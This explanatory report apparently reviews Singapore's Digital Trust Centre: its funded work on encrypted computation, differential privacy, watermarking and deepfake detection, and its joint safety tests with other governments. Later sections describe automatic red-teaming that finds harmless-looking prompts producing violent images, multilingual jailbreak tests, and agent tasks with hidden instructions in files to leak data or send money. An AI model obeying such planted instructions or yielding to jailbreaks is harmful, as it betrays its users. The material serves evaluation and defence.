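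According to the acknowledgement, only one of the six authors, Hanzhang Qin, was supported by DTC-IGC-07, and he also had grants from the National Natural Science Foundation of China. Singapore's Ministry of Education funded two of the others. The mismatch is not improper and arises because a grant usually pays for part of a researcher's time, and researchers work on several projects at once and credit all their funders.

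The paper is also not evidence that the blockchain project produced nothing. The project's main product may be software that the company partner uses, or a different paper. The same applies to most of the innovation projects. If A\*STAR built a system that alerts preschool staff to accidents without identifying the children, the best evidence would be a preschool that uses it, and a search of the academic literature could miss that.

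An acknowledgement without a grant number is even weaker evidence. The one in this paper begins with the funders' standard sentence, which doesn't identify a project. From that sentence alone, a reader could not tell which call the money came from, or whether it came through a call at all. So a paper can count as a result of a listed project only if its subject matches the project's title. Papers should be a better guide to the nine research grants, because researchers normally publish what they find in a three-year university project.

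## Funded research on computing with private data

Hospitals could train better diagnostic software on each other's patient records, but confidentiality rules often stop them from sharing, just as they stop banks from comparing customer lists. Companies face a similar problem when they want to run confidential letters through someone else's AI model. When Teo launched the Digital Trust Centre (DTC) in 2022, she argued for investing in technologies that "preserve data privacy while the data is being analysed", according to iTnews Asia's *Singapore launches centre to research digital trust technologies*. In its 2023 research call, the DTC asked for ways to compute without disclosing the raw data or the model that analyses it, and named a weakness in each of the main methods.

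### Encrypting, splitting or staying put

*Homomorphic encryption* lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers it can't read. A hospital, for example, can send encrypted records to a cloud company, which does the calculation and returns an encrypted answer that only the hospital can open. In 2009, Craig Gentry described the first scheme that allowed both addition and multiplication. According to the *UN Handbook on Privacy-Preserving Computation Techniques* (2023), the earliest schemes were too slow to use and their keys were too large, but an IBM software library later made the method several orders of magnitude faster. The DTC still considered it too slow in 2023, partly because ciphertexts (the encrypted blocks of data) are so large. The DTC also objected that searchable encryption, a narrower method for finding records in an encrypted database, can let the server learn something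 from the pattern of a user's searches.

*Multi-party computation* divides the work among the owners of the data. Suppose three hospitals have treated 120, 80 and 200 patients with a rare disease and want to know only the total. Each hospital breaks its number into three random pieces, keeps one and sends one to each of the others:

| | Piece for hospital A | Piece for hospital B | Piece for hospital C | Secret number |
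|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 45 | 310 | −235 | 120 |
| Hospital B | −150 | 60 | 170 | 80 |
| Hospital C | 90 | −20 | 130 | 200 |
| Sum of pieces | −15 | 350 | 65 | 400 |

Each hospital adds up the pieces it holds and announces the sum. The three sums add up to 400, the correct total, and no hospital has seen another's number. Sharing the pieces took six messages among three hospitals and would take 870 among thirty. Multiplying secret numbers takes extra rounds of messages. The DTC named heavy communication and computation as obstacles to using the method with many parties or complicated calculations.

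*Federated learning* leaves each party's data in place, as in the innovation project on ships' fuel consumption. Typically, each shipping company would train a copy of the model on data from its own voyages and send the adjusted settings to a coordinator, who would average them and send the result back for another round. Averaging can work badly if one company runs tankers and another runs ferries. The DTC asked for better ways of choosing, combining and updating models to lose as little accuracy as possible.

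Federated learning also has a privacy weakness that the DTC did not mention in its summary. Attackers may be able to identify people from the model updates alone, according to a project description on CORDIS, the European Union's database of the research it funds. Keeping the raw data local is therefore not enough protection, so researchers often combine federated learning with encryption or added noise.

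In a *trusted execution environment*, the processor sets aside a sealed area, called an enclave, that even the computer's operating system can't look into. The hardware can also sign a report that shows an outsider which program the enclave started with. According to *Cross-Chain Sealed-Bid Auctions Using Confidential Compute Blockchains* (2025), Intel's version is the most widely deployed. Anyone who relies on it depends on Intel's own system for checking those reports, and attackers have forged the reports and extracted secrets through side channels, which are indirect signals such as timing. In 2023 the DTC raised a narrower concern, that a developer needs specialised knowledge of one maker's platform, which may be of little use on another's.

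### Differential privacy

All of these methods protect data during computation, but the result can still reveal private information. If only two hospitals had taken part in the example above, either could have subtracted its own number from the total and found the other's. *Differential privacy* limits what anyone can learn from the result, so it complements the other methods rather than replacing them, according to *Privacy Technologies for Financial Intelligence* (2024).

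It works by adding randomness. Let M be a randomised procedure, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one person's record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Changing one person's record can make any result at most e^ε times as likely. At ε = 0, each result would be just as likely whatever that person's data, which gives perfect privacy but makes the results useless. A larger ε means less noise and weaker protection.

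The simplest example is *randomised response*, which S. L. Warner proposed in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* in 1965 as a way to get honest answers to awkward survey questions. Each person answers a yes-or-no question truthfully with probability 0.75 and gives the opposite answer with probability 0.25. Someone with the trait therefore says yes with probability 0.75, and someone without it with probability 0.25. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, as it is for the answer no, so e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

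Suppose 30% of people have the trait. The share who say yes is 0.30 × 0.75 + 0.70 × 0.25 = 0.40. A researcher who sees only the 40% can recover the correct share, (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.30, without knowing whose answers were true. A yes does raise her estimate of the chance that a particular person has the trait, from 30% to 0.225 / 0.40, or about 56%.

Randomised response makes survey estimates less accurate. In an ordinary survey of 1,000 people, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) would be about 1.4 percentage points. With randomised response it is about 3.1, and reducing it to 1.4 would take roughly 4,600 people.

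Much of the error in the count comes from protecting respondents from the researcher. They scramble their own answers, so they don't have to trust whoever collects them, an advantage that *Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication for Users' Data Sharing Decision and Comprehension* (2020) also notes. If they trusted the researcher, she could collect honest answers and add noise once, to the total. At the same ε, this standard method would typically shift the count by one or two people in 1,000.

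The DTC described the difficulty as balancing privacy and utility. The balance is easy to find for simple models such as linear regression and decision trees, according to *Protecting trained models in privacy preserving federated learning* (2024), a post by the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. It can be much harder when a program has to make decisions about individuals. In a simulation of a national aid programme in *Enabling Humanitarian Applications with Targeted Differential Privacy* (2024), a paper the DTC did not fund, differential privacy with ε of about 4 increased the number of people wrongly left out by 115,000. In a second simulation, of lending to people without a credit history, ε of about 3 cut profits by 430%, turning a profit of $100 into a loss of $330.

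Those values of ε already give weak privacy protection, since e^4 is about 55. The researchers had some interest in showing the standard version at a disadvantage, because they were proposing their own variant, which did far better in both simulations. Even so, a lender might refuse to use the standard version because of these results.

### Classifying text that the server can't read

The DTC's *Selected Publications* page is a poor guide to what the grant paid for. Of the 18 papers it lists as internal, two date from 2016 and one from 2021, before the centre existed, and another is about communicating with visible light. The papers' acknowledgements are better evidence. Two 2026 papers on homomorphic encryption credit the Trust Tech Funding Initiative.

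The earlier of the two papers, *MOAI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), presents a system for running a language model on encrypted text. The customer encrypts a text, the cloud company runs the model on it, and the customer decrypts the result. The model was BERT-base, a small model from 2018 that companies use for jobs like sorting documents.

In the encryption scheme used by Zhang and colleagues, one ciphertext holds 32,768 numbers in separate slots, and a computer can add or multiply two ciphertexts slot by slot. Adding up numbers within a single ciphertext takes much more work, because the computer first has to rotate the contents to line them up, and rotation is one of the slowest operations. A language model constantly has to add up long lists of numbers. The main idea was to arrange the data so that the numbers in many of these lists are in the same slot of different ciphertexts,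 where ordinary addition is enough. The model's matrix multiplications now need 9,648 rotations, compared with 22,224 in THOR, the best earlier system of this type.

MOAI took 284 seconds per text, compared with 602 for THOR. Zhang and colleagues took THOR's time from its developers' paper instead of running the system again, though both teams used an Nvidia A100 graphics processor. On the newer Nvidia H200, MOAI took 141 seconds.

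That last figure is an average over 256 texts, which the system processes together. Each text can have up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a full batch has 32,768 tokens, exactly enough to fill a ciphertext. The batch takes about ten hours on the H200, and no answers are available until it finishes. The 284 seconds is almost certainly the same kind of average, which would mean a batch takes about 20 hours on the older processor. THOR handles one text at a time, so it could classify a single letter in ten minutes, much sooner than MOAI.

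MOAI is suited to overnight work. A bank could plausibly use it to have an outside company sort a few hundred short complaints from the previous day, but it would not work for a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues give document classification as the typical use.

Encryption barely affected the answers. On three public tests, one of which involves judging whether a film review is positive, the encrypted and ordinary versions differed on 73 of 10,287 answers. Accuracy fell by 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points.

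### Training on text that the server can't read

A model that a company can adapt to its own documents is more useful than one it can only query, but adapting it takes more computation. In *FELID*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used encrypted examples to fine-tune a model, which means continuing its training for a particular task. The server never has access to the unencrypted examples, and the changes to the model stay encrypted too.

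To keep the work manageable, the researchers left the original model unchanged and trained a small add-on. For a matrix of 768 × 768 weights, or 589,824 numbers, the add-on has only 3,072. They also replaced a step that is awkward to compute under encryption with a simpler formula, following an earlier system by Rho and colleagues.

FELID can also fill its ciphertexts with batches of different sizes. With a batch of 16 texts, a typical size for fine-tuning, MOAI's method would leave over 90% of the slots empty.

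Training on one batch of 16 examples took 650.6 seconds, compared with 5,238 seconds for the earlier system by Rho and colleagues. Rho's team had used commercial software and a different processor, so Zhang's team reimplemented their method and ran both systems on an H200 GPU. This comparison is fairer than the one with THOR if Zhang's team reimplemented the earlier system well.

Training is still slow despite the eightfold speedup. On one processor, a single pass through 3,200 training examples (200 batches) would take about 36 hours, and the five passes used in the paper would take about seven and a half days. The earlier system would have taken two months to do the same job.

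Few companies would want the resulting model, which has two layers, against twelve in BERT-base. On one of the three public tests, which involves deciding whether one sentence follows from another, it got about 60% right, where guessing would get about 50%. This is due more to the model's small size than to the encryption, since it scored much the same after ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues conclude that encryption had a minimal effect on quality. This is fair for one of their two versions, whose average score across the tests fell from 0.750 to 0.746. The other's fell from 0.755 to 0.736, mostly because it became worse at judging how similar two sentences are.

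### What still takes the time

Each multiplication on encrypted numbers uses up part of a ciphertext's capacity for further calculation. Before the capacity runs out, the computer has to refresh the ciphertext, a slow step called *bootstrapping*. The two papers give enough detail to separate bootstrapping from the rest of the computation.

| System | Task | Refreshing (seconds) | Everything else (seconds) | Total (seconds) |
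|---|---|---|---|---|
| THOR | Classify one text | 338 | 264 | 602 |
| MOAI | Classify one text (average) | 228 | 56 | 284 |
| Rho and colleagues | Train on 16 texts | 1,094 | 4,144 | 5,238 |
| FELID | Train on 16 texts | 407 | 244 | 651 |

MOAI and FELID cut the time for everything except refreshing by about 80% and 94%, respectively. Refreshing now takes 80% of the time in MOAI and 63% in FELID. Even if the rest of MOAI's work took no time, it would still need 228 seconds per text, so the next big improvement has to come from refreshing that takes less computation or from faster processors. The 2023 call was right about the obstacle, and three years later these papers have considerably reduced it but not removed it.

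### How close the work came to companies

The DTC wanted researchers to work with industry, and they did so on both papers. Lam, the centre's director, co-wrote both with staff of Ant International or its affiliate Ant Group. The work came out of Ant's joint laboratory with NTU. Both papers credit funding from Ant and the government, but an outsider can't tell which paid for what.

Neither paper gives a grant number, unlike the one by Chen and colleagues, and none of the 17 listed projects is about encrypted language models. The work probably came from the DTC's own researchers, not a winner of either grant call. If so, it is an example of research funded outside the calls.

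There is no sign in either paper that Ant uses the systems. The researchers tested them on public data, not on Ant customers' records or in an Ant product. This matters little for measuring speed, because the encrypted calculation takes the same time whatever the text is about. It matters more for accuracy, because a real loan application is longer than 128 tokens and nobody has shown how well these systems would do on one. FELID's designers also assume an "honest-but-curious" server, which may try to learn private data but always runs the agreed program. A bank buying the service would want proof that the server had run that program, and one project from the research call is about verifying computations done by a dishonest party. The researchers published their code for both systems, so another company could try them.

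Other work by the centre started from a company's or a government's problem. Its publications page lists a demonstration, with IMDA and the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, of sharing data to prepare for pandemics. It also lists a case study with Meta, from IMDA's sandbox for privacy technologies, on advertising without the cookies that track people across websites. *A sandbox study proposal for private and distributed health data analysis* (2025) cites two more of IMDA's sandbox case studies, one on healthcare services and one on Mastercard's work against cross-border fraud. These trials are closer to commercial use than the encryption papers, but IMDA ran them with the companies, so they provide little evidence of what the DTC's research grants achieved.

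The ship-fuel project is a better test of the grants, because the innovation call required a company partner with a real problem. NTU announced the grant to Yan Ran, an assistant professor, in *Award of DTC Digital Innovation Grant* (July 2025), but did not name the company. If the twelve-month project began around then, it ended in mid-2026, and the most useful evidence now would be a shipping company using the model to plan its voyages.

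## Funded research on testing AI models and identifying generated content

The Digital Trust Centre (DTC) has funded research on testing AI models since its 2023 research call. Most of the public money for identifying generated content appears to go through a different centre, which the government launched a week before it made the DTC its AI safety institute. Zhang and colleagues could judge their encrypted systems by speed and by how often the answers differed from those of ordinary calculations. Researchers who test an AI model for false statements, bias or harmful output, however, first have to decide what counts as a failure, and the result depends heavily on that decision. The same difficulty applies to tools meant to detect machine-generated pictures or text.

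### What the tests measure

A hallucination test compares a model's statements with something the tester already knows. HKU Business School's *Beware AI's Tall Tales*, a test in Chinese, separates factual errors from errors of faithfulness. A factual error contradicts the world, such as the wrong year for a treaty. An error of faithfulness departs from the user's material or instructions, such as a contract summary that includes a clause not in the contract. Most models in the test controlled errors of faithfulness better than factual errors, which makes sense because the model is given the contract but not the treaty. The best results came from two versions of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025 and has since replaced.

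*XTRUST* (2024) uses a simpler method, in which the tester gives a model a statement in one of ten languages and asks whether it is factual or hallucinated. ChatGPT and GPT-4 shared the best average, 47.9%, which is slightly worse than random guessing if half of the statements were true. Google's Gemini scored 50% in Korean and 0% in Russian. *XTRUST* attributes the gap to limits in how developers control hallucination, but even guessing gets some answers right, so a score of zero looks more like refusals or answers that the scoring program couldn't read. These models are long out of date, but the scoring problem is still relevant, as is the difference between spotting a false statement and not producing one.

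Tests for unfair bias often use questions that the given information can't answer. For example, a tester might describe two colleagues, aged 25 and 68, one of whom missed a video call, and ask which of them can't use the software. The right answer is "unknown". If the tester then adds that the younger colleague had never opened the program, the right answer becomes the younger colleague. BBQ, a widely used set of such questions, covers many groups. *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024) describes a version in which any answer except "unknown" to the first question counts as bias, as does a wrong answer to the second. A model that blamed the younger colleague without evidence would score as badly as one that blamed the older colleague, so the score doesn't separate prejudice from simple mistakes.

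*COMPL-AI Framework* also includes a test that measures how likely the model is to produce each of two paired hostile statements, without asking it any questions. If the model consistently favours one side of the pairs by a statistically significant margin, the test counts it as biased. This can reveal a prejudice that the model has learned to keep out of its answers, though users may never see its effects.

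The DTC's 2023 definition of fairness is that a decision stays the same when one attribute changes. This is easiest to apply to tables of data such as loan applications. According to *Fairness Mediator* (2025), most early automated fairness tests were built for such tables, and researchers have only recently focused on language models. One DTC project, at A\*STAR, is meant to include "repair" as well as testing. Repair can mean retraining a model or correcting it while it runs. One method estimates the direction in a model's internal numbers that corresponds to a bias and subtracts it.

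A robustness test measures how much worse a model does when its input changes in ways that shouldn't matter. If a model recognises 95 of 100 clear photographs but only 80 of them after blurring, its accuracy has dropped by 15 percentage points. The test covers only the changes that the tester thought of, so a model that handles blur may still fail on a photograph taken at night. In 2023 the Digital Trust Centre asked for research on how models handle ordinary changes like these, and on attacks that extract private information from a model.

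### An automatic test of image generators

*ART* (2024) credits the Trust Tech Funding Initiative, as do the two encryption papers by Zhang's team and the optimisation paper by Chen and colleagues, but it is the only one of the four that tests whether an AI model is safe. It describes an automatic red-teaming system, which searches for inputs that make a model misbehave. Much red-teaming imitates an attacker, but ART focuses on ordinary users who type a harmless request and get a violent or sexual picture.

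ART runs in a loop. One AI model analyzes the latest picture and suggests a change to the prompt, the text used to request a picture. Another model rewrites the prompt, and the image generator generates a new picture. Ready-made detectors evaluate the results, four for the prompts and six for the pictures.

The researchers ran the loop for 50 rounds, five times over, for each of seven categories of harm, including violence, hate and self-harm. Counting the starting prompts, this gave 255 prompts per category and 1,785 in all. They set aside every prompt that a detector judged unsafe and had the generator draw five pictures from each of the others. A prompt counted as a success if the detectors flagged at least one of its five pictures. These are the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an openly available image generator:

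| Source of the prompts | Prompts judged harmless | Harmless prompts that led to a flagged picture, as a share of all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photo captions | 97% | 6% |
| Curiosity, an earlier automatic method | 91% | 44% |
| Groot, an earlier automatic method | 44% | 30% |
| ART | 88% | 56% |

The comparison with Groot is a little unfair because the researchers used 33 published prompts per category, which Groot's developers had written for other image generators.

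The 56% is a poor estimate of the risk to an ordinary user because ART searches for prompts that fail. The 6% for photo captions is closer, but probably too high. A caption counts toward it if any of six detectors flags any of five pictures, so false alarms add up. If each picture had a 1.3% chance of being flagged, about 6% of captions would have at least one flagged picture. *ART* attributes most of the 6% to detectors that react to anything negative in a picture.

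The detectors also disagree widely about what is harmful. The generator drew 1,185 pictures for the violence category, on which one detector raised 400 flags and Stable Diffusion's built-in safety filter raised 24. *ART* attributes part of the disagreement to who labelled the detectors' training data. Most of the labellers for the strictest detector were from North America, while three researchers from Asia labelled the data for two others. A Singaporean regulator using such a test would have to decide whose judgement the detectors should reproduce.

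The main experiments used three versions of Stable Diffusion from 2022 and 2023, without the filters that a commercial service would normally add, so the percentages don't apply to any generator that a company would choose in 2026. In separate case studies, the researchers also got unsafe pictures from DALL·E 3 and Midjourney, which do have filters.

The method has remained more useful than the reported figures. One round takes about 20 seconds, so 1,785 prompts take about ten hours of computing, and a developer could repeat the test after each change to a model. The success rate varied unpredictably with image size and with how closely the generator had to follow the prompt, so a developer would have to run the test at the settings that customers use.

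*ART* gives no DTC grant number. Its subject fits the research-call project at NTU on the risks of diffusion models, which is meant to produce generators free of toxic content. But that project could not have started before December 2023, and the paper came out in May 2024, so some of the work may be older than the grant. The researchers also credit a doctoral award from AI Singapore and a grant from the Ministry of Education.

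Other state funders independently pay for similar tests. *EH-Benchmark Ophthalmic Hallucination Benchmark and Agent-Driven Top-Down Traceable Reasoning Workflow* (Pan, Bai and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of hallucination in AI for eye medicine and credits AI Singapore and A\*STAR but not the Trust Tech Funding Initiative. Singapore therefore funds more research on testing AI than a search for the initiative's name would find. It is hard to judge how much the DTC's own projects on hallucination and fairness have added to this research, because the centre lists them without results.

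### Three ways to trace content

*Provenance* means where a text, picture or video came from and what has happened to it since. Knowing this doesn't settle whether something is deceptive. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) reproduces a fake photograph of General Ulysses S. Grant that somebody pieced together from three 1864 photographs, long before AI, while a generated drawing in a children's book deceives nobody. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that people like to ask whether AI made something because the question looks technical and avoids disputes over what anyone should be allowed to publish. But someone still has to decide, for example, whether a news photograph sharpened by a phone's software counts as made by AI.

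*Signed metadata* is a record attached to a file. The program that makes a picture writes down how and when it did so, computes a short fingerprint of the picture, and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check whether anyone has altered the picture or the record. OpenAI supports C2PA, a shared standard for such records, according to *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025).

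A forger without the key can't produce a valid signature, but anyone can remove the record by taking a screenshot, which creates a new file without it. Most genuine pictures have no record either, so a missing record doesn't prove that a picture is fake. The signature confirms only the source, so a news agency can sign a photograph whose caption is false.

*Watermarks* put the signal in the content itself. To mark a picture, software changes it too slightly for people to notice, and a program with the right key can detect the change later. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* favours adding the watermark during image generation rather than afterwards.

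A text generator can mark its output with a statistical preference for certain words. Before choosing each word, it uses a secret key and the previous word to select a list containing a quarter of its vocabulary, then favours words on that list wherever several would do. The list changes with every word, so a reader doesn't notice the preference. Someone with the key can rebuild the lists and count how many of the text's words come from them.

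Take a text of 200 words. A person who knows nothing of the lists would hit them about 25% of the time, or 50 times. Suppose the count is 90. The standard deviation is √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75) = √37.5, or about 6.1, so

z = (90 − 50) / √37.5 ≈ 6.5

The count is 6.5 standard deviations above what chance would give. The odds of that happening to an unmarked text are below one in a billion, as long as the words behave roughly like independent draws. The evidence weakens quickly if someone rewrites the text or if it is short:

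| Text | Words | Expected by chance | Found | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 200 | 50 | 90 | 6.5 |
| 120 of the words replaced | 200 | 50 | 66 | 2.6 |
| Untouched but short | 40 | 10 | 18 | 2.9 |

In the rewritten text, 45% of the 80 remaining original words are still on their lists, which gives 36 matches, and 25% of the 120 new words are on theirs, which gives 30. Real rewriting reduces the matches further because each list depends on the preceding word, so a new word can also affect whether the next word matches.

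A university could lower its threshold to catch rewritten essays, but it would accuse more honest students. Lowering the threshold from 75 favoured words out of 200 to 66 would increase the number of unmarked essays wrongly flagged from fewer than ten in every 100,000 to several hundred.

Image watermarks have a similar weakness. *The Brittleness of AI-Generated Image Watermarking Techniques* (2024) examines what happens to a watermark when another AI model redraws the picture with much the same content. Watermarking also depends on whoever runs the generator, and people who run an open model on their own computers can leave the watermark out.

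Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) note in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* that companies in many places are coming under a legal duty to mark or label such content, including under the European Union's AI Act. According to *SoK* (2024), California's AI Transparency Act requires generated pictures, video and audio to carry a hidden disclosure that the provider's own detection tool can read. The requirement does not cover text, which is understandable because rewriting easily weakens a text watermark.

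Developers can build *detectors* without help from the generator's maker. They train a program on many real and generated examples until it picks up the statistical differences between them. The program learns the patterns of the generators in its training data, and a new generator may produce different ones. A detector that did very well last year may therefore do little better than guessing on pictures from this year's generator, and its users may not notice because it still gives confident answers.

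### Who pays for this work in Singapore

The safety institute lists content assurance, its work on generated content, as one of its four initial areas of interest. On the institute's page, the Digital Trust Centre describes two research topics in this area. The first is distinguishing human work from machine work, for purposes such as detecting plagiarism. The second is identifying who created harmful media so that they can be held accountable, for which the centre suggests using watermarks.

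A watermark must hold much more information to trace text to a person than to flag it as AI-generated. The word count above is for a single yes-or-no answer. Identifying one user among a million takes about 20 such answers, since 2^20 is just over a million, and a short message has little room for them. The company would also have to keep a record of which mark belongs to which customer.

None of the 17 titles on the Digital Trust Centre's list of grants mentions watermarking or provenance. The institute's page links six of the nine research projects to areas of its own work, but none of those areas is distinguishing human from machine-made content or tracing where content came from. Some of the links are loose. For instance, the page lists a project on checking calculations done by untrusted computers under improving language models. The centre's own staff may work on watermarks, but the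 grant calls have funded little or no such work.

The government assigned that work more explicitly to the Centre for Advanced Technologies in Online Safety (CATOS). MDDI's *Online Trust and Safety Research Programme* (2024) describes a S$20 million programme, running from 2023 to 2028, that the ministry leads. CATOS, which A\*STAR hosts, has to build tools that detect deepfakes (convincing fake images or recordings of people) and false claims, study what makes people susceptible to them, and test watermarking and content authentication.

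Four months later the government raised the total to S$50 million over five years by adding S$30 million from the NRF, according to MDDI's *Centre for Advanced Technologies in Online Safety (CATOS) to Receive S$50 Million* (2024). The new total includes the first S$20 million, so adding the programme's budget to the centre's would count that money twice. CATOS and the DTC have equal grants from the same national research plan.

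Only part of the S$50 million can be for provenance. The ministry said the extra S$30 million would mainly support detecting hate, discrimination and other harmful content, open calls for research proposals, and a sandbox where developers can try out their tools. It mentioned watermarking only when describing the first S$20 million, and didn't say how much of that money would go to watermarking. CATOS is the most likely source of most of the money for identifying generated content, but the amount could be quite small.

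The NRF lists a third source of funding, the ministry's programme against online harms, Combatting the Weaponisation of the Internet, which funds universities and research institutes. Its relationship to CATOS is unclear from the official pages, so total funding for work on online harms may be more than S$50 million.

When she launched CATOS, Teo, in *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Online Trust and Safety Forum*, called it complementary to the DTC, whose work she described as data sharing, digital identity and algorithms for evaluating systems. Under that division, the DTC examines systems and CATOS examines what circulates online. The division became less clear when the safety institute took on content assurance. The two centres also draw on some of the same people. According to A\*STAR's *Hidden hazards*, the director of CATOS, Yang Yinping, is a senior scientist at the A\*STAR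 institute that hosts two of the DTC's research projects, on fairness and on reinforcement learning. Sharing an institute could make cooperation easier, but could also make it harder to tell which grant paid for a result.

### Accuracy in the laboratory and in use

CATOS is meant to build tools that people can use. Thian reports in *Singapore launches Centre for Advanced Technologies in Online Safety (CATOS)* that Yang named system engineering as one of the centre's three pillars, alongside research. By January 2024 more than 30 people, including engineers and adjunct members, were working on the centre. MDDI said that CATOS would license tools that proved effective or offer them under service agreements. It also announced an agreement with the software company Adobe to explore provenance technology, including plug-ins that would help publishers attach a record of origin to articles and pictures.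 CheckMate, a volunteer group that lets people forward a dubious message to a WhatsApp number and get a verdict, would try out the centre's fact-checking tools.

The ministry's two notices give no error rates for any of these tools, which is unsurprising because they date from the centre's first months. Laboratory error rates wouldn't be enough to judge how the tools perform in practice, because laboratory tests often use equal numbers of real and fake items, and few other settings have that mix. The table below shows results per 10,000 items for a hypothetical detector that catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine items.

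| Where it runs | Fakes among 10,000 | Fakes caught | Genuine items flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test | 5,000 | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| Messages that people forward as suspicious | 4,000 | 3,800 | 300 | 93% |
| Everything on a social network | 100 | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| The same network, with a new generator (60% caught) | 100 | 60 | 495 | 11% |

A social network that deleted everything this detector flagged would delete mostly genuine posts. The detector suits CheckMate much better, because CheckMate's users have already done some of the sorting. The 40% in the second row is only a guess at the share of their messages that would be fake, but even at 10%, about two in three flags would be correct.

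WhatsApp usually compresses a photograph when someone sends it and drops the file's original metadata. Compression can blur the small traces that a detector relies on, and a signed record is unlikely to survive. Adobe's approach suits a newspaper that wants to vouch for pictures on its own website. For a picture forwarded through several family chat groups, CheckMate's volunteers would have only a detector, a watermark if the generator added one, and their own enquiries.

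## The AI safety institute and its joint tests with other governments

On 22 May 2024 the Digital Trust Centre (DTC) announced in a one-sentence notice that it was now Singapore's AI safety institute. Since then, the institute's most visible work has been a series of joint tests with other governments' institutes, most of them covering several languages. The tests have found weaknesses in AI systems, but the samples are small and the automatic grading is often unreliable.

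### What the designation changed

The DTC gained four areas of interest: testing and evaluation; the safe design, development and deployment of models; content assurance; and governance and policy. Its listed topics include making a trained model forget something it has learned and using one language model to write attacks on another. Part of the research programme is relabelled older work, since the six funded projects linked to the institute come from the 2023 research call, which closed nine months before the designation.

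IMDA leads on policy and foreign partnerships, and the DTC leads on technical work, but the division isn't strict. IMDA ran a regional testing challenge in 2024 and signed a research agreement with Microsoft in 2026.

Neither body appears to have gained any legal power over AI developers. The Singapore AI Safety Institute describes its work as testing, studies of AI's effects on society, and international partnerships. It claims no right to make a company hand over a model, disclose its test results or delay a release. The institute can therefore test only what anyone can download or rent, or what a company agrees to share. The published joint tests seem to have used only models that were already available.

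### Safeguards in ten languages

Most of the joint testing takes place through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links government AI safety bodies. Singapore co-leads the network's testing work, according to GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*. In the second joint exercise, Singapore led a group that also included Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The group tested whether a model's safeguards work as well in other languages as in English.

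*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which had 699 prompts in its full English version. Of these, 251 were jailbreaks, which try to get a model to break its safety rules or insert a conflicting instruction. Another 148 concerned private information, and there were 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts in all, partly by machine, and native speakers checked them. Besides English, the languages were Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

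Singapore ran the prompts on two openly available models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, using its own testing software, Moonshot. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable. People from the institutes then judged the answers too, and their judgment overrode the model's when the two differed.

On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Vij and colleagues don't reveal which model is which, so a company choosing between them learns little. Most languages scored slightly below English, and all came within about 10% to 15% of it. Jailbreaks were the weakest area. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models responded acceptably to only about half of them. But on privacy, one model scored about 14% lower in English than in its best other language.

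The jailbreak score of 50% is fairly solid, because the margin of error with 251 prompts is about six percentage points either way, far too small to explain such a low score. The margin can reach ten points for a category with 100 prompts, so many of the smaller differences between languages could be due to chance. These margins don't include errors from poor translation.

Good translation may not be enough either. One prompt was about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian institute, which marked the Cantonese answers, pointed out that Eliot's copyright expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so the request was harmless there. The institute had translated only the questions on privacy and intellectual property. The models did reasonably well in Cantonese, but the tests included no Cantonese jailbreaks.

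The machine judge disagreed with people on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% for Japanese, 15.0% for Telugu and 10.6% for Mandarin. Since the gap between English and the other languages was at most about 15%, a test that relied on this judge alone could miss a real gap or show a false one.

Most often, the judge accepted an answer that began with a warning but then gave harmful help. In one case, a user had a lock of hair from a named person and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test needs and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the answer, but the human marker thought it encouraged the user. The case was a close call, and most languages had only a few markers to decide cases like it.

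### Agents that can act

The network's third exercise tested AI agents equipped with tools such as email or a web browser. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report on two strands of it in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*. Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the strand on hacking.

Singapore's strand had 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Hindi was new, and Malay and Cantonese had been dropped. Some tasks were plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but involved a file with a hidden instruction to send private data or money to a stranger. In the rest, a harmless request carried a risk that the agent had to notice, such as a request to post tweets from a file when one of the tweets contains a password. The tools only imitated real services, so no agent could do real damage.

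A larger commercial model passed 46% of the tasks on average, and a smaller open one passed 23%. These pass rates are much lower than those of the earlier exercise, but they measure something different, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or couldn't carry it out. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English ended in technical failure, so an incapable agent could get the same score as an unsafe one. Seah and colleagues treat the drop only as a sign that agents may be harder to make safe.

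The sample is also too small to rank the languages. With 156 tasks and a pass rate near 46%, the margin of error is about eight points either way. The two models together had a pass rate of about 40% in English, compared with about 35% overall, but only one of them did better in English, so the exercise doesn't show that agents are safer in that language.

Both models used as judges this time did worse than the judge in the earlier exercise. One disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. They were usually too lenient. When a user asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, the judges classed the request as harmless. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so machine judges are a poor substitute for native speakers in the languages where testers may be hardest to find.

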